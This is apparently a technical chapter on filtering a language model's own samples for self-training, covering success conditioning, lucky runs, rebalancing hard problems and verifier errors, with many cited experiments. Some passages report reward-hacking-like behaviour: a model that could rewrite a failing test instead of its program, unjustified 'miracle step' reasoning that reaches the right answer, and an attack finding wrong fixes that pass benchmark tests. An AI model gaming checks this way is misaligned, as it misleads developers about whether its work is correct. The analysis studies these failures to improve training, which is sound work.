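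The samples must be held out because a model can easily memorise the few it trains on. A model that closely fits the three or so accepted samples from Problem B has a low training loss, but it may be no more likely than before to produce other acceptable solutions. The developer also wants the model to solve new problems, for which there are no training samples. How much it improves on those depends on how well the network generalises, which Russo's theorem does not address.

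Learning from only a few successes may improve a model very little. In *EndoRSI* (2026), a paper on endoscopic robots, a robot that repeatedly learned only from its own successful trials stopped improving at 3 successes in 21. The main version reached 17 in 21, but it also learned from failures and used different instructions and execution settings, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the shortage of successes.

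In some tasks, successes are so rare that no practical dataset would contain enough of them. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, constructed a task with no randomness in the environment, in which learning the right first move takes on the order of 10^(H/2) runs, where H is the number of steps. The data must include an entire successful run, whereas dynamic programming, which works out the value of each step from the steps that follow, needs only data on the individual steps. Dynamic programming can also join the good part of one run to the good part of another, which imitating whole successful runs cannot do in general.

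### Why rare actions gain little

Conditioning on success multiplies an action's probability by h(s,a)/h(s), which is at most 1/h(s), so a rare action can become much more likely only where the usual actions nearly always fail. Suppose the base model takes some action with probability one in a million, that action always succeeds, and the other actions succeed half the time. Conditioning raises the action's probability to only about two in a million.

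The chi-squared divergence reflects this caution because it restricts increases in the probability of rare actions more tightly than KL(new‖old) does. Let δ be the base policy's probability of a rare action, and suppose the new policy's divergence from the base policy has a fixed limit. As δ shrinks, the highest probability the new policy can give the action falls in proportion to √δ under chi-squared, but only in proportion to 1/log(1/δ) under KL. With δ at one in a million and a limit of 1, that maximum is about 0.001 under chi-squared and about 0.095 under KL.

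Dropping a common action produces a much smaller chi-squared divergence than switching to a rare one. In one of Russo's examples, the base policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. A policy that always takes one of the common actions has a chi-squared divergence of 1.04 from the base, compared with 49 for a policy that always takes the rare action. TRPO instead limits KL(old‖new), which is infinite for both policies because each gives zero probability to actions the old policy took.

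In success conditioning, the limit varies with the action-influence, so these rates don't cap the gain at every state. If only the rare action ever succeeds, the influence is close to 1/δ and exact conditioning raises that action's probability to 1, but a developer would need about 1/δ samples to see it succeed once. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes a related limit in language-model training, where leaving out negative examples keeps the trained model closer to the one that produced the samples and limits its progress until the developer samples again.

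### Luck that the model cannot reproduce

Filtering keeps an agent's lucky runs as well as its skilful ones. Three papers from 2022 showed how serious this problem can be, mostly for return-conditioned models, which learn to predict the next action from the situation and the total reward (the return) that the run eventually earned. To use such a model, the developer specifies a high return, and the model takes the actions that usually preceded that return in the training data.

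In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) describe an agent that tries three actions equally often. One always returns 1. Another is a gamble that returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Among the runs that earned exactly 1, a third used the gamble. A model conditioned on a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, although the first action would earn it 1 every time. They prove that, even with unlimited data, such a model reliably reaches a goal only if conditioning on the goal leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged.

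They saw the same problem in a version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random and the agent wins by making a 128 tile. A return-conditioned model won 57% of games, and training it on all five million frames instead of 5% of them did not help. Their alternative method, which won 81%, groups runs so that a run's group is independent of the environment's randomness, then conditions on each group's average return.

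Brandfonbrener and colleagues give two further examples. In one, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.9, and a gamble gives 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. Only the gamble can give 1, so a model conditioned on a reward of 1 always gambles and averages 0.1. In the other, every outcome is 0 or 1. The base policy takes a good action in 10% of runs and a bad action in the rest. The good action succeeds 90% of the time and the bad action 10%. Both actions therefore produce the same number of successes, so the policy conditioned on success takes each half the time. It succeeds with probability 0.5, far below the 0.9 it would achieve by always taking the good action.

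Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, found a different problem in methods that train a model on many goals at once by relabelling each run with a goal it reached, whatever the model was aiming for. The data for one goal then include actions the model took while pursuing others. Conditioning improves on this pooled behaviour, but the pool may be much worse than the model's behaviour when it was aiming for that goal. In their two-goal example, the new policies earned about 13% less than the old ones. Correcting for the pooling made a median difference of only 3% on a standard set of tasks, but 149% when they skewed the actions in the data and 62% when they skewed the goals. The problem disappears with a single fixed goal, because there is no pooling. The usual filter also avoids it, because it checks each output against the problem the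 model was trying to solve.

Russo replies that conditioning did harm in the return-conditioned cases because the evaluation measured something other than success as training had defined it. Paster and colleagues had their gambler imitate runs with a reward of exactly 1, but judged it by its average reward. If training and evaluation count the same event as success, the identity holds and exact conditioning can't make the policy worse.

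The example with outcomes of 0 and 1 meets that condition. Its base policy succeeds 18% of the time and its action-influence is 1.78, so conditioning should raise the success rate to 50%, and it does. Brandfonbrener and colleagues count this as a failure because they compare it with the optimum of 90%, while Russo counts it as an improvement on 18%. Russo thus answers the charge that imitating success makes a policy worse, but concedes that one round may leave it far from the best. Eysenbach and colleagues' objection still applies when goals are pooled, because the guarantee compares the new policy with the pool.

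The environment adds no randomness to text generation, so partial solutions appear in the accepted data exactly as often as a model following p+ would write them, which is why M is 1. The verdict must also be deterministic. Suppose a model writes two programs equally often, one that always passes its tests and one that passes half the time because of a timing bug. The model's pass rate is 0.75. The unreliable program makes up a third of the accepted samples, so imitating those samples raises the pass rate only to 0.83.

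Agents that depend on outside systems don't have this protection. Suppose the earlier agent, which needs a file from a server that responds half the time, succeeds in 90% of runs when the file arrives and in 10% when the request times out. Only a tenth of its successful runs then contain a timeout, so the model gets little practice at recovering from a failure that will occur in half of its future runs. If nothing else is random, M is 5, and the same excess loss gives an error bound more than twice as large.

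One remedy is to judge an action by how well runs usually go after it. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a value function on all of a robot's runs to predict progress towards completing the task. They labelled each action by whether it improved on the prediction and trained the policy on good and bad actions together, with the label as an input. On some of the hardest tasks, which included making espresso and folding laundry, the full method more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The method also used human corrections, so the gain did not come from the labels alone. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) conditions only on the parts of the outcome that the agent controls. It did better than return conditioning in highly random environments but could not combine good parts of different runs.

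### Turning a score into a pass mark

When outputs receive a score rather than a pass or fail, the developer has to decide what counts as success. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the developer can accept each output with a probability equal to its score. The acceptance rate then equals the average score, so Russo's guarantee applies to the average score too. Developers more often accept everything above a threshold. This can produce a larger improvement, because a threshold may separate good actions from ordinary ones more sharply than their average scores do. But it can also favour actions with erratic scores that are occasionally very high.

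Russo tested this on a bandit with 100 arms. One special arm pays 0.9 on average, with little variation. The other 99 average 0.5, with payoffs often close to 0 or 1. The base policy picks uniformly. Moderately high thresholds raised the average reward more than random acceptance did, but thresholds beyond a certain point lowered it below its starting value. The table covers a simplified version in which the 99 ordinary arms all have the same distribution, Beta(0.5, 0.5), and the special arm has Beta(18, 2).

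| How the developer accepts outcomes | Probability of the special arm after training | Average reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| With probability equal to the reward | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Reward above 0.98 | 0.6% | 0.502 |

The special arm exceeds 0.8 in 92% of draws, compared with 30% for an ordinary arm. But it exceeds 0.98 in only 5% of draws, compared with 9% for an ordinary arm, so a threshold of 0.98 favors lucky draws from ordinary arms.

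In general, the first-order gain from a threshold, divided by the gain from random acceptance, is

√(I_threshold / I_score) × correlation

where I_threshold is the action-influence when success means passing the threshold, and I_score is the action-influence under random acceptance. The correlation is between an action's effect on the chance of passing the threshold and its effect on the average score. At 0.8 the square root is 2.6 and the correlation is 1, so the threshold gains 2.6 times as much. At 0.98 the correlation is −1.

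Exact conditioning avoids this reversal for text with a deterministic score. A model that reproduced the accepted distribution would write only outputs above the threshold, so its average score would also be above it. The reversal can still occur if the score is noisy, as when a language model judge gives the same answer different marks on different occasions. A strict threshold then favours answers that happened to be marked too high.

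### Measuring how far the model moved

Because relative gain and policy change are equal under exact conditioning, a developer can check for a gain without generating outputs from the new model. Russo proposes taking held-out successful outputs and computing the chi-squared divergence between the new and old next-token distributions at every position. Summing the divergences within each output, then averaging across outputs, estimates the first-order relative improvement. This takes one pass through each model and no new verifier verdicts. The calculation has to include every possible next token, because the tokens in successful outputs are already a biased sample of what the base model would write.

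If this number is close to zero, the model has hardly changed. Either the base model's choices had little influence on success, as in the two-armed bandit, or training failed to teach the model how successful outputs differ from the rest. Comparing the two models' losses on the held-out outputs can't distinguish these cases, because the losses are nearly equal in both. But if the verifier always gives the same text the same verdict, a pass rate well below 1 means that some choices affect success, so training probably failed.

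A large divergence from the base model is harder to interpret, because it can come from a model that got worse. On Problem A, treating each solution as one action, p+ has a divergence of 0.25 from the base model. A broken model that always gave the wrong answer would have a divergence of 4 and a pass rate of zero. The divergence equals the gain for p+, but a trained model may differ from p+. Measuring the change in the log-probability of accepted solutions would reveal the problem, because those solutions become less likely under the broken model.

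Even for p+, the sum is only a first-order estimate. In the proof example, if we treat everything after the opening as one action, the sum is 4.24, while the true relative gain from 0.22 to 1 is 3.55. Tokens that were extremely rare under the base model can also dominate the sum. If a token's probability rises from one in a hundred million to one in a thousand, that token alone adds about 100. Russo leaves open how well the measure tracks improvement in large-scale training.

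## Which problems survive the filter, and how to rebalance them

The calculations so far have taken one problem at a time. In practice a developer filters samples from thousands of problems together, and the hard ones yield fewer accepted samples than the easy ones. Let q(x) be the share of all draws that go to problem x. The share of x in the accepted data is then

q+(x) = q(x) Z(x) / Σ_x′ q(x′) Z(x′)

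where the sum runs over all problems and equals the overall acceptance rate. If a developer draws equally from the two example problems, Problem A supplies 0.8/0.9 of the accepted samples, or 89%, and Problem B supplies 11%. The verifier checks only outputs, but the filter still changes how often each problem appears.

These shares are averages over many draws. With few draws, a hard problem can be missing from the accepted data entirely. Eight draws on Problem B all fail 43% of the time (0.9^8), while eight draws on Problem A all fail about three times in a million. With eight draws per problem on a pool of 1,000 problems like A and 1,000 like B, the accepted data would lack about 430 of the B-like problems and probably none of the A-like ones.

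The same problem can be easy under one verifier and hard under another. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust. The strongest, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 97.51% of them. It wrote a machine-checkable proof that a program met its specification for only 13.82%. Replacing tests with proofs would make the accepted data more trustworthy but leave far fewer problems in it.

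### Why the mix matters to a shared model

Maximum likelihood on the accepted data minimises

Σ_x q+(x) E_{y∼p+(·|x)}[ −log p_θ(y|x) ]

A model of unlimited capacity could set its output distribution for each problem independently. The best choice for each problem would be p+(y|x) for any positive weight q+(x), so Problem B would end up with the same distribution at 11% of the data or at 1%. If a problem's share were exactly zero, the loss would not constrain the model's outputs for that problem.

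A real network uses the same parameters for every problem, so fitting one problem can worsen the fit on another. Suppose a model opens each solution with either a direct calculation or a general argument, and a single parameter s sets the probability of a direct calculation on both Problem A and Problem B. Accepted solutions open with a calculation 90% of the time on Problem A and 20% of the time on Problem B. Maximum likelihood sets s to the average of these rates, weighted by each problem's share of the accepted solutions, which is 0.89 × 0.9 + 0.11 × 0.2, or 0.82. On Problem B, the model would then open with a calculation about four times as often as the accepted solutions do.

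With equal shares, s would be 0.55. The KL divergence of the model's openings from the accepted ones would fall from 0.92 to 0.26 nats on Problem B and rise from 0.02 to 0.29 on Problem A. Rebalancing improves the fit on the hard problem but worsens it on the easy one, so whether to do it depends on which problems the developer cares about.

Large networks can tell such problems apart, so the conflict is milder. But developers train them for a limited number of steps, and a problem with a small share gets few updates. They also want the model to solve new problems, and a dataset that is 89% easy contains few examples of whatever methods the hard ones need. (Reinforcement learning also weights problems by pass rate, through its gradient.)

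### How much of the hard end disappears

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, measured how filtering removed hard problems from MetaMathQA, a set of synthetic math solutions. In the part they examined, its developers had sampled several solutions to each MATH training problem and kept those with the right answer. MATH problems have human difficulty ratings from 1 to 5 (hardest). Level 5 is the largest group, but it supplied only 10.5% of the accepted solutions, and 51.1% of level-5 problems were left with no solution. The shift toward easier problems is milder on GSM8K, where most problems are easy enough to solve within a few samples.

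*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) used a much smaller dataset of 100 counting problems and drew eight samples for each from the base model. It classed a problem as hard if at most one sample was correct, and as easy if at least six were. Of the 34 hard problems, 20 had no correct samples and 14 had one. Filtering for correctness would therefore keep 14 solutions to the hard problems and at least 198 to the 33 easy ones.

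A stricter check shifts the surviving problems further toward easy ones. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, filtered programs with tests written by a language model. They required each program to pass one, two, three or four tests, and trained on 70,000 accepted programs at each setting. Going from one test to two raised the average benchmark score by 3 points, but requiring more than two lowered it. They had another model rate the difficulty of the surviving problems and found that each extra test had disproportionately removed hard ones. They attributed this partly to faults in the tests.

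The pattern also appears with formal proofs. *RePro* (2026) rewrote MATH problems and kept only those for which it could produce a verified proof. The retention rate fell substantially as difficulty rose, so *RePro* sampled until each difficulty level had about 200 problems.

This loss is not visible in the accepted data, because a problem that never passed has no row in the file. A developer needs to record the number of draws and passes for every problem, including the zeros, and compare the distribution of pass rates before and after filtering. In the two-problem example, the average pass rate is 0.45 across the pool but 0.72 when each problem is weighted by its number of accepted samples.

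### Experiments in which filtering seems to hurt

A model trained on filtered data can perform worse than one trained on all the data if filtering removes hard problems as well as wrong answers. Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) report such a case in *OpenCodeReasoning*. They had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write 445,618 solutions to problems from CodeContests, a competitive-programming dataset, and ran each solution on up to 50 tests. About a third passed. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on three selections of these solutions and tested it on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming problems, and on held-out CodeContests problems.

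| Training data | Samples | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.59 |
| Only those that passed | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.34 |
| Only those that failed | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.53 |

These results don't show that failed programs are better teaching material. The unfiltered set is three times as large as the filtered one, so the 7.1-point gap between them mixes the effects of quantity, difficulty and correctness. The sets of passing and failing solutions are equal in size, but Ahmad and colleagues found that the failing ones came from harder questions. Because models reason for longer on harder problems, the failing set probably also has more text to train on, despite having the same number of samples. On CodeContests, the advantage of the failed solutions shrinks to 0.19 points.

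In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) compared filtered answers with a random sample of the same size. They generated 63,200 answers with DeepSeek-R1, applied a filter, sampled 31,600 question-answer pairs from what remained, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. For mathematics data, picking answers at random gave an average score of 41.6 across eight benchmarks. Keeping answers that a GPT model judged correct gave 40.0, and training on all 63,200 gave 41.9. No answer filter in mathematics, code or science brought a significant gain over training on all the answers, so they dropped answer filtering.

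These comparisons still did not hold the mix of questions fixed, and the choice of questions mattered a good deal in the same project. Keeping the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest worked best for code, improving results by about 6% over random selection. For mathematics, the best method was to keep the questions to which a model wrote the longest answers, which improved results by about 4%.

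*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that filtering coding data lowered benchmark performance, "primarily because it disproportionately removed examples with challenging prompts". Earlier Llama 3 models gave each response one point for correctness and one for style, and only responses with both points were kept. Meta's developers then revised responses to the hardest prompts until they met the same criteria, and they report that this gave the best results. They give no figures for the drop or the recovery, and their filter relied on a model's judgment rather than on running tests. Still, the result is consistent with their explanation, because the revision restored hard prompts without lowering the standard.

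Experiments by Wu and colleagues on command-line tasks suggest the opposite. Filtering raised the score by 2.2 points on tasks that span two codebases, with half the data, and by only 0.4 points on tasks within one codebase. The two-codebase tasks were much harder for the teacher, whose pass rate was 49.2% on them and 72.3% on the one-codebase tasks.

Failures make up a larger share of the unfiltered data on hard tasks, so filtering removes more bad examples there, but it also removes more hard tasks. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that removing the failures mattered more in their case, but the evidence is weak. If the spreads they report across six benchmark runs are standard deviations, the 2.2-point gain has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which doesn't include any variation between training runs.

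### Separating correctness from difficulty

Holding the problems fixed would settle the question. Gureja and colleagues took one solution that passed and one that failed for each of about 41,000 problems, and fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set. The model trained on passing solutions scored 3 points higher on average across the benchmarks. The "correct" solutions passed an average of 85% of their tests and the "incorrect" ones 5%, so the experiment compared mostly right programs with almost entirely wrong ones.

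They also varied difficulty directly, using two datasets that each had 40% medium problems. One had 40% hard and 20% easy problems, and the other had the reverse. Training on the harder mix gave a score 6 points higher, even though they had lowered the pass mark to 60% of the tests to find enough hard examples. Difficulty had a larger effect than correctness, but the two effects aren't directly comparable, because each depends on how large a contrast the experimenters chose.

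A developer can run a similar ablation on their own data. They choose a fixed number of solutions for each problem that has both accepted and rejected samples, and keep that number the same across the first three datasets below.

| Dataset | Problems | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Passing | Matched | Accepted samples only |
| Failing | Matched | Rejected samples only |
| Unfiltered | Matched | Drawn at random, whatever the verdict |
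| Passing, harder mix | More from hard problems | Accepted samples only |

Comparing "passing" with "failing" measures the value of correctness. Comparing "passing" with "unfiltered" is closer to the decision a developer faces, which is whether to filter at all. The harder mix, with the same total number of samples, measures the effect of difficulty. Training should use the same number of steps and several random seeds for each dataset, and solution lengths should be matched or at least reported.

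*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B models on three sets of 5,000 programs, one verified, one failing and one randomly chosen. All three sets lowered pass@1 on a programming benchmark, but the verified set lowered it least and notably raised pass@5 and pass@10. This favours verification, but matching the sets by size alone is not enough. Unless they also cover the same problems, part of the difference could again come from difficulty.

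Matching is also limited to problems with at least one success and one failure. With eight draws, Problem A qualifies 83% of the time and Problem B 57%, and a problem that never passes cannot qualify. The result therefore applies to problems of medium difficulty, and the comparison excludes the hardest ones, which the argument about filtering was originally about.

### Drawing until hard problems have enough

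The most direct way to rebalance the data is to keep sampling each problem until it has k accepted solutions. This takes k/Z(x) draws on average, which for k = 40 is 50 draws for Problem A and 400 for Problem B. If the sampling settings stay the same, each accepted solution still follows p+(y|x), so the quota changes the mix of problems but not the distribution of solutions within a problem.

Tong and colleagues tested two such rules against equal draws. One collects 40 correct solutions for every problem. The other makes the number of correct solutions proportional to the fail rate, 1 − Z(x), with 192 for the hardest problems and at least one for the easiest. Under the second rule, Problem A would get about 38 correct solutions from roughly 48 draws, and Problem B about 173 from roughly 1,730 draws. The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to write solutions to the GSM8K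 and MATH training problems, and built three datasets of about 590,000 examples each. The table gives the average score over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model trained | Equal draws | Equal quotas | Quotas by fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

Because the datasets are equal in size and come from the same generator, this is better evidence that the mix matters than the comparisons of filtered and unfiltered data. The gains are also on harder problems, as one would expect. For Llama3-8B, quotas by fail rate raised the MATH score from 39.7 to 46.6 but slightly lowered the score on the easier GSM8K, from 81.7 to 81.1.

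The models that were already strong gained only about a point. Tong and colleagues suspect that these models had already learned most of what the training problems could teach, and that new problems would therefore help more than new solutions. Wu and colleagues found something similar with a strong base model. Training on 17,558 environments, with one task and one solution each, gave a score of 53.2%. Adding the same number of new environments raised it to 56.0%, while adding a second solution to each existing task raised it only to 53.9%. Repeated runs varied by 2 to 4 points, so the ranking is tentative.

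Filling the quotas takes many samples. To fill them for over 95% of the problems, Tong and colleagues drew about 150 million samples, which took about 160 days on one A100 GPU. Over 99% of these samples never entered a dataset. Limiting the draws per problem avoids most of this sampling. With at most 2,048 draws per problem, over 90% of problems reached the equal quota, using about 5 million samples in total. Quotas by fail rate needed a limit of at least 8,000 draws and more than 15 million samples to do as well.

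One solution per hard problem doesn't seem to be enough, though it would take far less compute. When Tong and colleagues added a single correct solution for each problem that equal draws had missed, scores on MATH hardly improved. One solution helps much more for easy problems. In small datasets with quotas by fail rate, guaranteeing each easy problem one solution raised accuracy on GSM8K by about 8 points.

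*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) applies the same idea during reinforcement learning. One version estimates each problem's pass rate and allocates draws in proportion to its inverse. The other keeps sampling a problem until it has K successes, which produces a similar allocation without estimating the pass rate.

More varied sampling can also find solutions that repeated draws miss. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) injected random embeddings into Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct while it sampled solutions to hard problems. With the same number of samples, this found at least one correct solution for 49.68% of the problems, compared with 23.75% for ordinary sampling. Fine-tuning on the larger collection gave a score 1.66 points higher, though the two collections differed in both size and the problems they covered. Injecting noise, like changing the temperature, means that the accepted solutions no longer follow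 the base model's p+.

All these methods give more weight to the solutions that most need checking. On Problem B, 60% of accepted solutions are lucky guesses. Lucky guesses make up 7% of the combined dataset with equal draws, 30% with equal quotas, and 49% with quotas by fail rate. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) also notes that hard questions leave the most room for improvement but yield few correct completions, and those may not reflect sound reasoning. A developer who rebalances should therefore inspect accepted solutions to the hard problems separately, because an average over the original dataset would have hidden most of the bad ones.

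### Caps and equal weights

Capping the number of accepted solutions kept per problem requires no extra sampling. With 32 draws on each example problem, about 26 samples pass on Problem A and about three on Problem B. A cap of ten, the limit that Singh and colleagues used, reduces Problem A's share from 89% to about 76%. A cap of three reduces it to about 55%, but keeps only five or six of the 29 accepted solutions. Capping also doesn't help with problems that have no accepted samples.

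*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) describes this trade-off for agents that fix bugs in real software. Each round drew 30 attempts per task and added the successful ones to the training data. Training on all of them was suboptimal because easy tasks dominated. A low cap on successes per task made the dataset too small, while a high cap skewed it towards easy tasks again. When a task had more successes than the cap allowed, those that took fewer rounds of model responses were kept first. Unlike random selection, this does not preserve p+.

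*GenX* (2024), a method for generating code and tests, keeps every correct program for a problem and picks one at random at each training step. Every solved problem then has equal weight, however many solutions it has. But the model trains on the three solutions to Problem B about as often, in total, as on the 26 solutions to Problem A, so each of the three is repeated more and the model is more likely to memorise it. Dividing each sample's weight by its problem's pass rate has much the same effect, but requires a good estimate of that rate.

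A developer can also change the mix of problems before sampling any solutions. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) scores the difficulty of each problem, splits every source of problems into an easier and a harder cluster, and drops the easier one. It then takes more examples from sources whose remaining problems are harder on average. This saves computation on problems the model would nearly always solve, but it worsens the shortage of accepted samples because the remaining problems have lower pass rates.

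### Problems that never pass

When all draws on a problem fail, the problem may be too hard for the model, or it may be faulty. Chen and colleagues drew 100 samples for each of the programming problems they had collected automatically. If none passed, they discarded the problem as either ambiguous or too difficult. This rule can discard sound problems that the model occasionally solves. A problem with a pass rate of 0.005 would fail all 100 draws 61% of the time.

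Drawing more samples doesn't help if the problem is faulty, and faulty problems can be common. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of real software issues with hidden tests. They used two language models to find suspect tests, then ran alternative fixes to confirm each fault. In their sample of original tasks, 74% of those that a 9-billion-parameter base model never solved in eight attempts had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A quota that sends most of its draws to unsolved tasks would use many of them on tasks whose tests no reasonable solution could pass. A sample that did eventually pass might have happened to match some detail the task never mentioned.

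Many of these tasks could be repaired. Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to the task description without revealing the solution, and accepted the repair only if the task then passed their audit. The base model's passes rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight on repaired tasks, but did not rise on unchanged tasks that were measured again. On one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of passes from zero to seven.

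They also trained models by reinforcement learning on sets of 512 tasks matched in difficulty. Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two held-out benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks. Dropping the tasks the model never solved brought no such gain. This removed most of the faulty tasks that gave no training signal anyway, but kept the faulty ones the model sometimes solved. So a developer should look at some of the unsolved problems before discarding them or sampling more solutions.

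If the problem is sound, the model may be able to fix a failed attempt. For one of its synthetic coding datasets, Meta gave Llama 3 the faulty program and its error messages and asked for a revision. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. Gureja and colleagues also allowed further attempts on hard problems, with feedback from the previous failure. In STaR, Zelikman and colleagues went further and used hints that revealed the answer.

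Repaired and hinted solutions do not come from the success-conditioned distribution. With an error message in view, the model may write a solution that it would hardly ever have produced from the problem alone. This makes such solutions useful for covering problems that filtering loses, but also harder to learn. Hints carry an added risk, because a model given the answer can write reasoning that reaches it without justifying it, and an answer check will accept that reasoning. Meta's version also has a loophole, since after a failed test the model could rewrite the test instead of its program.

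### Keeping answers that failed

The easiest way to keep hard problems is to lower the share of tests a program must pass. Gureja and colleagues tried this while holding the training set at 70,000 samples. Requiring programs to pass 60–80% of their tests generally gave better results than requiring them to pass all of them, but this depended on the quality of the tests. On a difficult benchmark, lowering the threshold from 100% to 70% raised the score by about a point when the tests covered edge cases thoroughly, and reduced it by half a point when the tests were basic.

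An agent's failed run can contain many good steps. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge each step of the failed runs, then trained on the good steps while keeping the bad ones as context. On a benchmark of software issues, this improved the resolution rate by 3.7 points, compared with 2.4 for discarding failed runs entirely. The method requires running a judge model, and the judge will mislabel some steps.

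Keeping every sample, as Guha and colleagues did, works only if the samples come from a better model than the one being trained. In their experiments, and in those of Ahmad and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, a stronger teacher wrote the solutions, so even a failed attempt could show the student better reasoning than its own. In self-training, the model's unfiltered samples follow p0, the starting model, and maximum likelihood on them has its optimum at p0. Training therefore needs some kind of verdict on the samples to favour success.

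Meta's results are consistent with this. Its 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models improved considerably when trained on data from a larger model. The 405-billion-parameter model did not benefit from training on its own output and sometimes got worse, so the developers began running the code it generated and keeping only what passed.

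## What the verifier accepts by mistake and what it never credits

Verifiers used to filter self-training data accept some bad outputs and reject some good ones. The same verifier can accept clean data on easy problems and mostly bad data on hard ones. Pass-or-fail grading also gives a model no reward for answering "I don't know".

### How much of the accepted data is good

Let c be the probability that a sample from the base model is good by the standard the developer cares about. The false-positive rate f is the probability that the verifier accepts a bad output, and the false-negative rate m is the probability that it rejects a good one. The pass rate is then

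Z = c(1 − m) + (1 − c)f

and the share of accepted outputs that are good, known as the precision, is

Precision = c(1 − m) / Z

Suppose the verifier accepts 5% of bad outputs and never rejects a good one. On a problem that the model truly solves 80% of the time, the pass rate is 0.81 and 99% of accepted outputs are good. On a problem that it solves 2% of the time, the pass rate is 0.069 and only 29% of accepted outputs are good. Bad outputs outnumber good ones 49 to 1 on the harder problem, so the 5% of bad outputs that the verifier accepts are still more than twice as numerous as the good ones.

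Filtering multiplies the ratio of good to bad outputs by (1 − m)/f, where m is the verifier's false-negative rate and f is its false-positive rate. Here m is 0 and f is 5%, so the ratio increases 20-fold. False negatives have little effect on this ratio. If the verifier also rejected 30% of good outputs, precision on the hard problem would fall from 29% to 22%. To raise precision to 90%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%.

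A developer observes Z rather than c, but rearranging the first formula gives c = (Z − f)/(1 − f − m). With the same verifier:

| Pass rate | Truly solved | Accepted outputs that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.789 | 1.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.474 | 5.3% |
| 0.20 | 0.158 | 21% |
| 0.10 | 0.053 | 47% |
| 0.06 | 0.011 | 82% |

A problem that the model never solves still has a pass rate of 0.05, so a quota of 40 accepted solutions would fill after about 800 draws, and all 40 would be wrong.

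In the two-problem example, lucky guesses are false positives if the developer cares about sound reasoning. The verifier's false-positive rate on Problem B is then 0.06/0.96, or 6.25%, and its precision is 40%. Correcting for difficulty by switching from equal draws to equal quotas amplifies these errors, raising the share of guesses in the accepted data from 7% to 30%. In a dataset of 1,000 accepted solutions, the switch adds about 156 sound solutions and 233 guesses for Problem B.

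Reinforcement learning has the same trade-off when it favours rare successes. In *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, Budianu and Bejar studied a method that weights each success by (N − K)/K when K of N attempts pass. With 16 attempts, a single success gets a weight of 15, while eight successes get a weight of 1 each. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts on a hard problem can therefore get the largest weight.

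### Errors in different kinds of check

A verifier that checks only the final answer accepts a correct one regardless of the reasoning behind it. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four annotators examine correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter model trained on answer matching. They sorted 131 faults into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it was valid, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero. In 21 cases, the model wrote the right result after reasoning that did not lead to it, which they call a miracle step.

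Memorized answers may explain some of the miracle steps. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other faults. They also tested stronger models on 32 questions that their own model had answered correctly only through faulty reasoning. The reasoning was faulty in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and in 12 of o4-mini's 25. The researchers chose these questions to expose the problem, so the rates on ordinary questions are probably lower.

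For code, the usual weakness is too few tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and an extended version with about 105 tests per task. Of the base model's samples that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones. This is a share of accepted samples, so it corresponds to 1 − precision rather than to f. It also overstates the problem. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that earned a reward in training but failed the extra tests, and found that 48% were actually wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%). The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

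Tests for larger software tasks also accept wrong solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an automated attack on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The attack found a wrong fix that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. This figure is the share of tasks for which a determined search can find such a fix, not the rate at which ordinary attempts produce one.

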